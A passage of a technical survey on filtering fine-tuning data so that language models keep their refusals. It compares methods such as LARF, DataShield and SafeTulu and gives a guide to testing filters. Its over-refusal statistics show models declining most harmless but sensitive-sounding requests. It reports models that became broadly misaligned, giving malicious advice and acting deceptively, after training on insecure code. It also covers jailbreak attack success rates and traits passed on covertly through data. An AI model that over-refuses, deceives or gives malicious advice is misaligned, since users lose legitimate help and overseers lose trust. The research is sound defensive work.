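Two datasets with the same information can have different effects on refusals. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three safety-trained models on harmless data about medicine, Python programming, and science and mathematics. They then had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite the answers in a structured, itemised format without changing their meaning, and fine-tuned the models again. The tests used 5,000 plain harmful questions and 5,000 versions altered to get past safety training. The attack success rates for Llama 3 were as follows:

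| Fine-tuning data | Plain, original answers | Plain, reformatted | Altered, original answers | Altered, reformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15.3% | 4.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% |
| Python | 4.3% | 2.7% | 73.4% | 36.7% |
| Science and mathematics | 3.7% | 1.5% | 57.3% | 32.2% |

Before this fine-tuning, Llama 3 complied with 4.4% of the plain questions and 36.7% of the altered ones. Across all three models, reformatting lowered the attack success rate in 17 of 18 comparisons. The layout may not fully explain this, because the model that rewrote the answers was safety-trained and its wording could also have helped.

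Removing statements such as "as an AI" from a fourth dataset, about Singaporean culture, made Llama 3 refuse far fewer harmful questions. GPT-4 had written the dataset's answers, and thousands of them included such a statement. The researchers rewrote the answers in the plainer style of the medical data, then made a second version without the statements. Llama 3 complied with 3.1% of plain harmful questions after training on the first version and 39.3% after training on the second. The effect was much smaller for Qwen2, which complied with 4.3% and 5.8%.

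These statements look like padding, so a quality rater might well give them low scores. Filtering them out could make the answers more pleasant to read but the model less safe.

The study also tested five reward models, which often serve as score-based filters. With each one, training Llama 3 on the 4,000 highest-scoring medical pairs gave a safer model than training on the 4,000 lowest-scoring pairs. This comparison of extremes doesn't show whether the top pairs would give a safer model than a random selection.

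The reward models were less reliable at comparing two versions of an answer. Four of the five scored most of the reformatted medical and coding answers lower than the originals, although training on the reformatted answers had generally produced safer models. The fifth, InternLM2, scored the reformatted version higher for 92% of the medical answers and 97% of the coding answers. Using most of these reward models to choose between versions could therefore weaken refusals.

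The evidence on lists conflicts. He and colleagues found many lists among the most damaging pairs, whereas *Picky LLMs* found that answers written as lists helped preserve refusals. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found lists risky. About 28% of all Alpaca responses were written point by point, compared with between 52% and 87% of the 1,000 pairs its method ranked as riskiest for each of three models. Those risky responses were also more than twice as long as average, so length or type of request could explain the association. *Picky LLMs* is a more direct test because it changed the format while keeping the content. This evidence does not support removing all lists as a safety filter.

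### LARF and DataShield

Several recent filters look for damaging pairs by how they affect a model's internal activations instead of by their content. Layer-Aware Representation Filtering, or LARF, works in three steps:

1. It finds the layer that most affects refusals by making each layer's weights slightly stronger or weaker and counting how many borderline harmless requests the model refuses.
2. It records the model's average activations at that layer for a set of harmful requests with compliant answers, and for the same requests with refusals.
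3. It compares each training pair with both averages and removes the pairs that most resemble the compliant answers.

If r is the activation for a training pair, the risk score is:

$$\text{score} = \cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r, r_{\text{safe}})$$

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. A harmless pair can get a high score because it is compared with how the model represents compliance, not with a list of forbidden subjects.

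DataShield, the method of Zhang and colleagues, measures how far a training response would move the model from its usual behaviour. Subtracting the average activations for refusals from those for compliant answers gives a compliance direction v. The researchers used 100 harmful requests for this, each with both kinds of answer. They then scored each training pair by:

$$\text{shift} = (h_{\text{data}} - h_{\text{own}}) \cdot v$$

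h_data is the average activation for the response in the dataset, and h_own is the average activation for the model's own response to the same instruction. Generating a response to every instruction would take too long, so the researchers replace h_own with the activation at the end of the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on 10,000 Alpaca pairs, with each filter removing the riskiest 20%. The table gives attack success rates on DirectHarm4.

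| Model | Before fine-tuning | All 10,000 pairs | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 23.8% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.0% | 61.8% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.5% | 61.8% | 34.8% | 26.8% |

Both filters helped, but Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 remained much less safe than before fine-tuning. The results on Dolly were worse, and some rows in the Dolly table are identical for different models and methods, which suggests a copying error. The comparison also has no baseline with a random 20% of the data removed, no capability scores and no measure of variation between training runs.

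*DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a different method with the same name, tested LARF on four other models fine-tuned on Alpaca. LARF lowered the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, by 11 to 36 points. Removing random pairs lowered it by only 2 to 3 points, so having less data explains little of the benefit. Scores on a general test set fell by about 2 points with LARF and 1.7 with random removal, so most of this loss came from having less data.

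Wu and colleagues' own filter combines risk estimates from three models. It led to lower attack success rates than LARF on all four models they fine-tuned, while general scores fell by at most half a point. None of those four models was used for the risk estimates, so a developer could score a dataset once and use the result for several models.

LARF had smaller effects on specialist data. Li and colleagues removed 2,000 of 10,000 pairs from datasets on code, biomedical questions and mathematics. This lowered the attack success rate by 4 to 6 points for code, but by less than a point for mathematics, compared with removing the same number at random. Accuracy on the specialist tasks stayed within a point of the random baseline. The attack success rates appear to come from 400 requests, so even a 6-point difference is only about two standard errors for a single model. Li and colleagues say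 that filtering alone can't fully prevent the loss of safety, and suggest combining it with safer training methods.

For several models, fine-tuning on the 1,000 Alpaca pairs that LARF or DataShield ranked safest brought the attack success rate close to zero, below the original model's rate. Such a result calls for checking that the model still works. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of fine-tuned models whose answers had become incoherent, which made automatic safety judgments unreliable. A model that had learned to give only very short answers might also appear safe because its answers contained too little detail to be useful.

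### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues applied a safety filter to a much larger dataset, the 939,343 pairs of Tulu 3. They removed the riskiest 20%, about 188,000 pairs, and called the rest SafeTulu. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, compares gradients on the same principle Jain and colleagues used to find pairs that help with a target task, except that the target here is behaviour the developer wants to avoid.

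A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so storing one for every pair is impractical. SimpleLoRIF projects the gradient of each layer it uses onto a 32-by-32 grid, then approximates the grid by two lists, u and v, of 32 numbers each. The similarity of pairs a and b is:

$$s(a,b) = \sum_{\ell} (u_\ell^a \cdot u_\ell^b)(v_\ell^a \cdot v_\ell^b)$$

The sum covers layers in the last four blocks of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reddy and colleagues computed gradients for all the Tulu pairs in about an hour on eight GPUs. They compared these with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset, grouped into clusters.

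They then fine-tuned four models on the full data, on a random 80%, on SafeTulu, and on the data left by each of two other filters. The first filter was score-based, with criteria written for safety. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored every pair from 0 to 5, and the researchers removed the worst 20%. The second was the earlier gradient method of He and colleagues. The figures below are attack success rates, averaged over three training runs, in a test that adds an optimised string of text to each harmful request.

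| Model | Full data | Random removal | Safety judge | He and colleagues | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate with every model. The same was true in a second test, which spread each harmful request over a conversation, but the improvement there was only 3 to 7 points. The abstract's reduction of "up to 22%" is relative, from 47.7% to 37.0% for Qwen. The three training runs make a lucky result less likely, but every model faced the same set of harmful requests, and another set might give different figures.

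The filter did little harm to capability. Across six tests of knowledge, instruction-following, mathematics, programming and medicine, no model trained on SafeTulu scored more than a point lower than the same model trained on the full data. On IFEval, scores fell from 43.8% to 43.4% for the small Llama model and from 66.9% to 66.1% for the large one, and stayed at 38.0% for Olmo. Qwen appeared to gain almost 9 points, but its full-data score had a standard error of 7.4, and random removal produced nearly the same gain.

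Training on SafeTulu made models safer with little or no increase in refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests. The share of these requests that they refused fell by 2 to 4 points for the two Llama models, hardly changed for Qwen and rose by 1.6 points for Olmo. With the judge's filter, it rose by 4 to 8 points for three of the four models. These refusal rates were high throughout, mostly between 48% and 74%, so the models were still poor at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

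Even with a detailed rubric, the safety judge did little better than removing data at random. A further test with Llama 3.2 1B showed that the judge's results also depended on how much data it removed.

| Share of data removed | Safety judge | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

Reddy and colleagues suggest that beyond 10% the judge ran out of damaging pairs and started to remove pairs that supported safety. The removal rates fit this explanation, since the judge removed 33% of WildJailbreak and 44% of WildGuardMix, two sets of safety training data in Tulu. It assessed each request together with its response, so it may have scored refusals lower because of the requests they answered.

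SimpleLoRIF removed similar shares of both sets, 39% and 41%, so losing safety data can't by itself explain why the judge did worse. In the paper's two examples from WildJailbreak, SimpleLoRIF removed a one-line refusal and kept a refusal that offered the user legal ways to spend time with dogs. The filter may have removed generic refusals and kept more useful ones, but two examples are too few to tell.

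The removed pairs also often contained failed attempts to run code, simple programming tasks and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive because they did not retrain with each type removed separately.

### The same response with a different instruction

A response can be acceptable with one instruction and harmful with another. Betley and colleagues showed this in their 2025 work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned models on ordinary coding requests paired with responses that contained security flaws the user had not asked for. According to Reddy and colleagues, the models then sometimes gave malicious advice, acted deceptively or expressed hostile preferences in conversations about topics other than programming.

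In one control, the instruction gave a benign educational reason for wanting insecure code. The responses contained similar flaws, but the broad misalignment did not appear. It did not appear in a control with secure code either. The model therefore seems to have learned something from how the response relates to the request, because the insecure code harms an unsuspecting user in the original dataset but is what the user asked for in the educational control.

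A filter that uses only the responses can't make this distinction, but one that uses both the instruction and the response could. A consistency check should score the educational pair as the better match, because insecure code is more predictable after a request for insecure code than after a request for a normal program. The signal may be very weak, however, because a single bad permission setting in a long program barely changes the average loss. A model that predicts the instruction from the response would probably predict the ordinary request even when the program is flawed. No one appears to have tried a mutual-consistency filter on this data.

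If it worked at all, such a filter would catch only harm that the user hadn't requested.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could separate 6,000 examples of insecure code from 6,000 examples of secure code. They measured how often a randomly chosen insecure example had gradients more like those of the model's misaligned answers than a randomly chosen secure example did, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. In models that had already become misaligned through training on insecure code, the figure was 60% for a Qwen model and 87% for a Mistral model. For the original models, it was 55% and 43%. The method can help trace the cause of misalignment after it appears, but these results give little reason to expect that it would have flagged the data beforehand.

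### Truthfulness

*MAIN* reports higher TruthfulQA scores than competing methods, but its comparison of filters did not include TruthfulQA, so the gain can be attributed only to the whole pipeline. Si and colleagues' NOVA filter (2025) addresses truthfulness more directly. It is designed to reduce hallucination, in which a model presents invented facts as true. Fine-tuning a model on responses that depend on facts it hasn't learned may teach it to make confident statements without the knowledge to support them.

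NOVA is designed to keep pairs whose content the model had already learned before fine-tuning. The model answers each instruction several times, and close agreement among the answers suggests that it has learned the subject. NOVA then checks whether the response in the dataset has the same meaning as one of the main groups of answers. A reward model also rates the pairs, so that the filter doesn't select familiar but poor responses. Si and colleagues reported that models trained on the selected pairs hallucinated less and still followed instructions well.

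A round-trip filter can also discard unfamiliar facts, such as the correct opening date of the Forth Bridge in the earlier example. By NOVA's reasoning, dropping that pair may do more good than harm, because a single fine-tuning example could be better at teaching the model to guess than at teaching it the date. Both filters may make a model less likely to invent answers, but they can't correct errors it has already learned. If it had firmly learned a wrong date for the bridge, both would keep a pair that gave that date.

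### Traits that pass through content filters

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to that trait. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any response that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. When the teacher was misaligned, students also gave some misaligned answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

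The effect generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models, so the lists probably carry patterns specific to one model. A list of numbers that follows the instruction would pass both a quality rating and a consistency check, so knowing which model wrote the responses is more useful here than either filter. Human-written responses avoid this problem.

Later work suggests the transfer is fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced most of it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have generated something different. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss largely stopped the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

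Activations can reveal some traits that are hard to see in the text. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, finds a direction in a model's activations for a trait such as malice, flattery or hallucination by comparing responses that show the trait with responses that don't. It then scores each training pair by the difference along that direction between the response in the dataset and the model's own response to the same prompt. DataShield's compliance score has the same form.

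Datasets with higher average scores tended to produce models with more of the trait, so a developer can use the scores to estimate the risk before training. The scores also flagged individual pairs in real chat data, including some that a language-model judge had missed. Some of the pairs that scored high for hallucination were answers to vague requests, in which the model had filled in missing details instead of asking for them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had counted such pairs as errors for the same reason.

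## Choosing, running and testing a filter

Suppose a developer has 100,000 candidate pairs but can train on only 20,000. No filter has outperformed random selection reliably enough to be a safe default, so the developer has to find out which faults are common in this pool, choose a filter that removes them and test the result. The numbers in this example are invented unless a source is named.

### Cleaning and labelling

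Simple programs can do the first cleaning by removing duplicates and near duplicates, empty or truncated responses, text in the wrong language and responses that keep repeating one phrase. They should also remove pairs that overlap with the test questions, because training on those would inflate the test scores. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, gives a workable rule, which is to drop any training example that contains at least half of the eight-token sequences in a test question. The rule ignores matches on stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols because they would cause false alarms. In the example, cleaning removes 10,000 pairs and leaves 90,000.

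The developer then draws 250 of the remaining pairs at random, reads them, and labels each one either "good" or with its main defect. A second person should label about 50 of the same pairs. If the two often disagree, they need a clearer definition of a good pair before they can judge any filter.

Suppose 150 of the 250 pairs are good. In another 60, the response answers a different question from the one asked. In 20 the answer is wrong, in 12 the instruction is vague, and in 8 the response complies with a request that the model should refuse. The share of good pairs in the pool is 60%, give or take 6 points. A sample of this size clearly identifies the most common defect but gives little information about rare ones.

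### Comparing filters on the labelled pairs

The developer runs each candidate filter on the labelled pairs and counts what it keeps. The candidates here are a score-based filter, which uses a strong model and written criteria, and a likelihood check, which keeps the pairs with the highest IRA, the measure of how much the instruction helps to predict the response. Each filter keeps half of the 250 pairs. A round-trip filter would be more useful if the pool were web text without instructions.

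| Pairs kept | Random half, on average | Score-based filter | Likelihood check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 75 | 90 | 93 |
| Answer to another question | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| Wrong answer | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Vague instruction | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Should have been a refusal | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Precision | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| Recall | 50% | 60% | 62% |

When all the filters keep the same number of pairs, precision and recall rank them the same way, since both then depend only on how many good pairs survive. The counts for each defect are more informative. Overall, the two filters differ by three good pairs, which could easily be chance. The difference for mismatched pairs, 10 against 24 out of 60, is much clearer.

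To compare overall precision more closely, the developer can label extra pairs that only one filter selected. Suppose each filter selects 45,000 of the 90,000 pairs, and 27,000 pairs are in both selections. The shared pairs affect both filters equally, so any difference in precision comes from the other 40% of each selection. Labelling 50 pairs from each unshared group would estimate that difference with a standard error of just under 4 points, compared with about 9 points for labelling 50 from each whole selection.

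A developer who adjusts the rating prompt or the cut-off to suit the labelled pairs needs new pairs to measure the result. *MetaCurate* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises a filter for records of coding agents at work. The final version did best of four tested on 220 records that had not been used in the revisions.

### Matching the filter to the defect

The likelihood check is the better first filter in this example because it removes more of the pairs with the most common defect. It lets through wrong answers and unsafe responses, but the developer can look for many of those separately by running code, comparing answers with known solutions and using a safety classifier. If wrong answers had been the most common defect, a strong rater or a direct check of the answers would have been a better first filter.

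| Defect | Filter likely to catch it | Cost | Characteristic mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate pair | Text matching, then embedding similarity | Very low | Removes useful variants of a task |
| Truncated or looping response | Simple rules | Very low | Removes songs, tables and code that repeat by design |
| Answer to another question | Likelihood check that keeps the best matches | Two readings by a small model | Drops open-ended requests and generic refusals |
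| Generated instruction that does not fit its web passage | Round-trip filter | One or two full generations | Drops unfamiliar facts and favours instructions that give away the answer |
| Wrong answer to a checkable question | Running the code or comparing with a known answer | Low if tests or answers exist | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected format |
| False claim in prose | Strong rater, ideally with a reference text | One call to a large model | Passes fluent errors that the rater does not recognise |
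| Broken requirement, such as a word limit | A program that checks the requirement | Very low | Passes responses that comply only superficially |
| Vague instruction | Rating of the instruction alone | One call to a capable model | Drops requests that are open-ended by design |
| Compliance that should have been a refusal | Safety classifier, or a rater with safety criteria | One reading by a small classifier | Removes refusals because the request sounds dangerous |

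The compute a filter needs depends mainly on how much text a model has to write. If each pair and its rating prompt total 600 tokens, a large model must read 54 million tokens to rate 90,000 pairs. A likelihood check has a much smaller model read a similar amount. A round trip with 300-token answers requires a model to write 27 million tokens, which is far slower than reading them.

Likelihood checks work better on ordinary responses than on long reasoning traces. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), a study of training data for reasoning models, reports that noise in long traces disrupts selection by perplexity, gradients or embedding similarity. For such pairs, checking the final answer is safer when it can be checked.

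When a model writes the pairs, it may be better to spend money on a stronger model than on a filter. *CuratorKIT* (2026) used Qwen models of three sizes to generate training data, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each set with and without filtering. Filtering raised a score for word overlap with reference answers from 0.523 to 0.539 with the smallest generator (1.7 billion parameters), but only from 0.573 to 0.576 with the largest (8 billion). Unfiltered data from the largest generator therefore led to a score 0.034 higher than filtered data from the smallest.

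### Dropping or rewriting

About 54,000 of the 90,000 pairs are good, and the developer needs only 20,000, so dropping bad pairs is the simpler option. Rewriting bad responses makes more sense for requests that are rare or hard to replace. If the pool has only 300 legal questions and half of the responses are poor, dropping those pairs would leave only 150.

Some developers of open models combine the two in this way. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics and web research, describes a pool of about 35 million reasoning examples for an earlier training stage. Rule-based cleaning kept 34.7 million. Another 201,000 had valuable questions but poor reasoning, so stronger models wrote new reasoning, and the examples went back into the pool after a check. When reasoning had stopped at a limit of 16,000 tokens, Olmo 3's developers regenerated it with a limit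 of 32,000 and discarded whatever was still incomplete.

The developer can rewrite a mismatched pair with a new instruction if the response is good, or a new response if the question is valuable. Rewritten pairs should go through the same checks as the others, since the model that rewrites them can add false details.

### Keeping topics, refusals and short answers

Refusals and short factual answers should skip the likelihood check. It would tend to remove generic refusals, and many score-based filters undervalue correct answers of a few words. Suppose the pool contains 1,800 refusals and 9,000 short factual answers. The developer sets these aside and includes 400 refusals and 2,000 short answers in the final data, so that each group keeps the share it had in the pool. The only checks are whether each refusal was warranted and whether each short answer is correct.

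That leaves 79,200 pairs for 17,600 places. The developer sorts them into about 20 topics, by clustering their embeddings or having a small model label them, and applies the likelihood check within each topic. Keeping the better half leaves 39,600 pairs. The answer checks and the safety classifier remove another 3,600. If three quarters of those 3,600 are bad, the share of good pairs rises from about 74% to 79%.

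The developer then draws the 17,600 pairs at random from the remaining 36,000, keeping each topic's share the same as in the original 79,200. If writing requests make up a tenth of the original set, 1,760 of the drawn pairs are writing requests, even if their responses are harder to predict than code. Drawing at random above a moderate cut-off also avoids favouring the odd pairs that often rank highest.

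Scores are less likely to distort the mix when they are used only to compare responses to the same request. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a large open model, describes this method for chat data. A model wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model chose the best. Every prompt can stay in the data, so this step doesn't change the mix of subjects even if the reward model scores some subjects higher than others. However, generating several responses takes more compute.

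### Setting up the test

The developer trains on four versions of the data:

1. All 90,000 cleaned pairs, with no quality filter.
2. A random subset.
3. A subset chosen by the score-based filter.
4. A subset chosen by the likelihood check.

The three subsets should have equal numbers of tokens, preferably response tokens. If responses average 300 tokens, 20,000 random pairs contain 6 million. If a filter selects responses that average 400 tokens, 15,000 pairs reach the same total. The subsets should also share the same topic quotas, refusals and short answers, so that they differ only in how the developer chose the remaining pairs. Training on all 90,000 pairs would exceed the planned budget, but the developer can get a rough answer by training a smaller model from the same family.

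Results for Alpaca show why the random subset is essential. In *RICO*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used ten methods to each select 15% of the dataset, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each selection. Nine of the methods beat training on the full dataset, which averaged 37.95 over 12 benchmarks, but only six beat a random 15%, which averaged 40.52. AlpaGasus, which uses ChatGPT's ratings, scored 40.42, well above the full dataset but slightly below the random subset.

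The tests should cover instruction-following (IFEval and a judged win rate), knowledge (MMLU or similar), attack success rate, and over-refusal (the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model declines). The judge should be a different model from the rater.

A model judge may favour whichever answer comes first, so it should see each pair of answers in both orders. In *RICO*, a model scored a win only if it won in both orders, or won in one and tied in the other. Tests of refusals can also use pairs. In Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), every safety test combines a request the model should decline with a similar legitimate one it should complete.

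The right measure also depends on what training follows fine-tuning. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B while leaving out, at each step, the examples whose loss had fallen most since the start. On MBPP+, this lowered the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt from 53.0% to 51.4%, but raised the share solved at least once in 16 attempts from 74.7% to 78.8%. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. Models fine-tuned with TailSFT gained up to 3.9 points in first-attempt accuracy after reinforcement learning. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore also measure success over repeated attempts.

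### How many prompts and training runs

Suppose the random subset gives a win rate of 56% and the developer wants to detect a 2-point difference. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If each model answers its own separate set of prompts, the number needed per arm is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 2 \times 0.56 \times 0.44}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}700$$

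Here p is the win rate and δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 sets the power. Halving δ quadruples the number of prompts needed.

Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces this number. If their outcomes differ on a share d of the prompts, the formula becomes:

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

| Prompts on which outcomes differ | Prompts needed to detect 2 points | Smallest difference detectable with 805 prompts |
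|---|---|---|
| 49% (unrelated outcomes) | 9,600 | 6.9 points |
| 30% | 5,900 | 5.4 points |
| 20% | 3,900 | 4.4 points |
| 10% | 2,000 | 3.1 points |

AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are therefore too few to detect a 2-point difference in any of these cases. A developer can estimate d from a first comparison of two models, then either collect enough further prompts or look only for larger differences.

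Testing on more prompts doesn't remove the variation between training runs. If the win rate has a standard deviation of 1 point across random seeds, the developer needs at least four seeds per arm to detect a 2-point difference, even with unlimited prompts. With four versions of the data, that is 16 training runs. A standard deviation of 1 point is plausible, since Malladi and colleagues report a spread of 0.93 points over three seeds for ordinary fine-tuning, measured on first attempts at MBPP+. Each seed in the random arm should also use a new random subset.

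Scores also vary when the same model is evaluated more than once. *Olmo 3* evaluated 14 models three times each and found an average standard deviation of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval, 0.88 on IFEval and 0.22 on MMLU. AlpacaEval and IFEval are the tests most often used to compare filters.

### Signs of a bad filter

Several problems are visible before or soon after training:

- The typical response length changes sharply, for example from a median of 180 tokens in the pool to 320 in the selection. The filter may be sorting mostly by length.
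- Whole topics disappear or lose most of their share.
- The data contains fewer refusals, or the trained model complies with more harmful requests.
- The model improves only on benchmarks judged by the rating model or a close relative. It may have learned that model's preferred style.

A model can score well on general tests even after it has become less likely to refuse harmful requests. In September 2026, Ai2, which develops Olmo, reported an example found by the interpretability company Goodfire. A later stage of Olmo's training, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, improved general capabilities but also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the change to examples in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it.

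Reading roughly 50 kept pairs and 50 removed pairs often explains a suspicious result. The pairs with the highest and lowest scores are especially useful because they show which features raise and lower the score most.

### How published recipes filter their data

Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 rely mainly on checks for specific faults rather than ranking everything by one quality score. The fine-tuning data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 has about 2.27 million examples. For one large set of Python problems, a model wrote up to 16 solutions to each, and those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1 were kept. When a request had explicit requirements, programs checked that the response met them. Other rules removed incomplete or repetitive reasoning and responses that mentioned other AI developers. A topic classifier helped remove requests the model could not serve, such as those for images, and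 reduce the number of simple greetings.

The report gives only qualitative evidence that topic filtering improved the model's behaviour. Its numerical experiments test which datasets to include. Adding up to 100,000 examples of precise instruction-following to a base set of 100,000 raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4, while the score on a programming test fell from 35.4 to 25.0. A developer comparing filters must therefore keep the mix of topics fixed, because changing it can affect scores this much.

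*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a smaller model in the same family, describes a similar set of checks for more than 18 million training samples. Rules removed malformed examples, repetitive reasoning and phrases associated with nationalistic narratives. Programs first verified instruction-following examples, then a model judge removed responses that complied only trivially. A safety classifier screened the responses to unsafe prompts. The report's account of fine-tuning does not compare filtered and unfiltered data.

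Both Nemotron reports also describe round-trip checks, but for translation. For Nano, a model translated mathematical theorems into a formal language, and translating them back helped to verify that the meaning had survived. For Ultra, the developers translated 45,000 English safety examples into six languages, translated them back and compared the results with the originals. They removed examples with a similarity below 0.8, about 10–15% in each language, and checked some of the best and worst by hand. They then sampled about 15,000 from each language to keep the set balanced. This check can detect a bad translation, but not a response that already failed to answer its prompt in the original English.

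*ZGCM-1* tests filtering directly by fine-tuning the same base model on three versions of one pool of examples. The first was filtered only by basic structural checks, the second also left out examples marked for review or deletion, and the third kept only those that passed the strictest checks of quality, style and capability.

| Test | Basic checks, 2.08 million | Broader filtering, 1.83 million | Strict filtering, 1.15 million |
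|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 72.6 | 71.2 | 71.9 |
| MATH-500 | 74.1 | 77.6 | 75.4 |
| BBH | 58.5 | 65.1 | 68.6 |
| MMLU | 72.6 | 70.6 | 71.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 73.8 | 65.0 | 67.6 |
| MBPP+ | 55.0 | 58.4 | 57.9 |
| Average | 67.8 | 68.0 | 68.8 |

The developers conclude that data quality matters more than quantity. The strictly filtered set gave a higher average score with 45% fewer examples, which saves training compute. But the 10-point rise on BBH accounts for the whole improvement. Over the other five tests, the average fell from 69.6 to 68.9, and the model solved about ten fewer of the 164 HumanEval+ problems. The developers also did not compare the filtered set with a random subset of 1.15 million examples.
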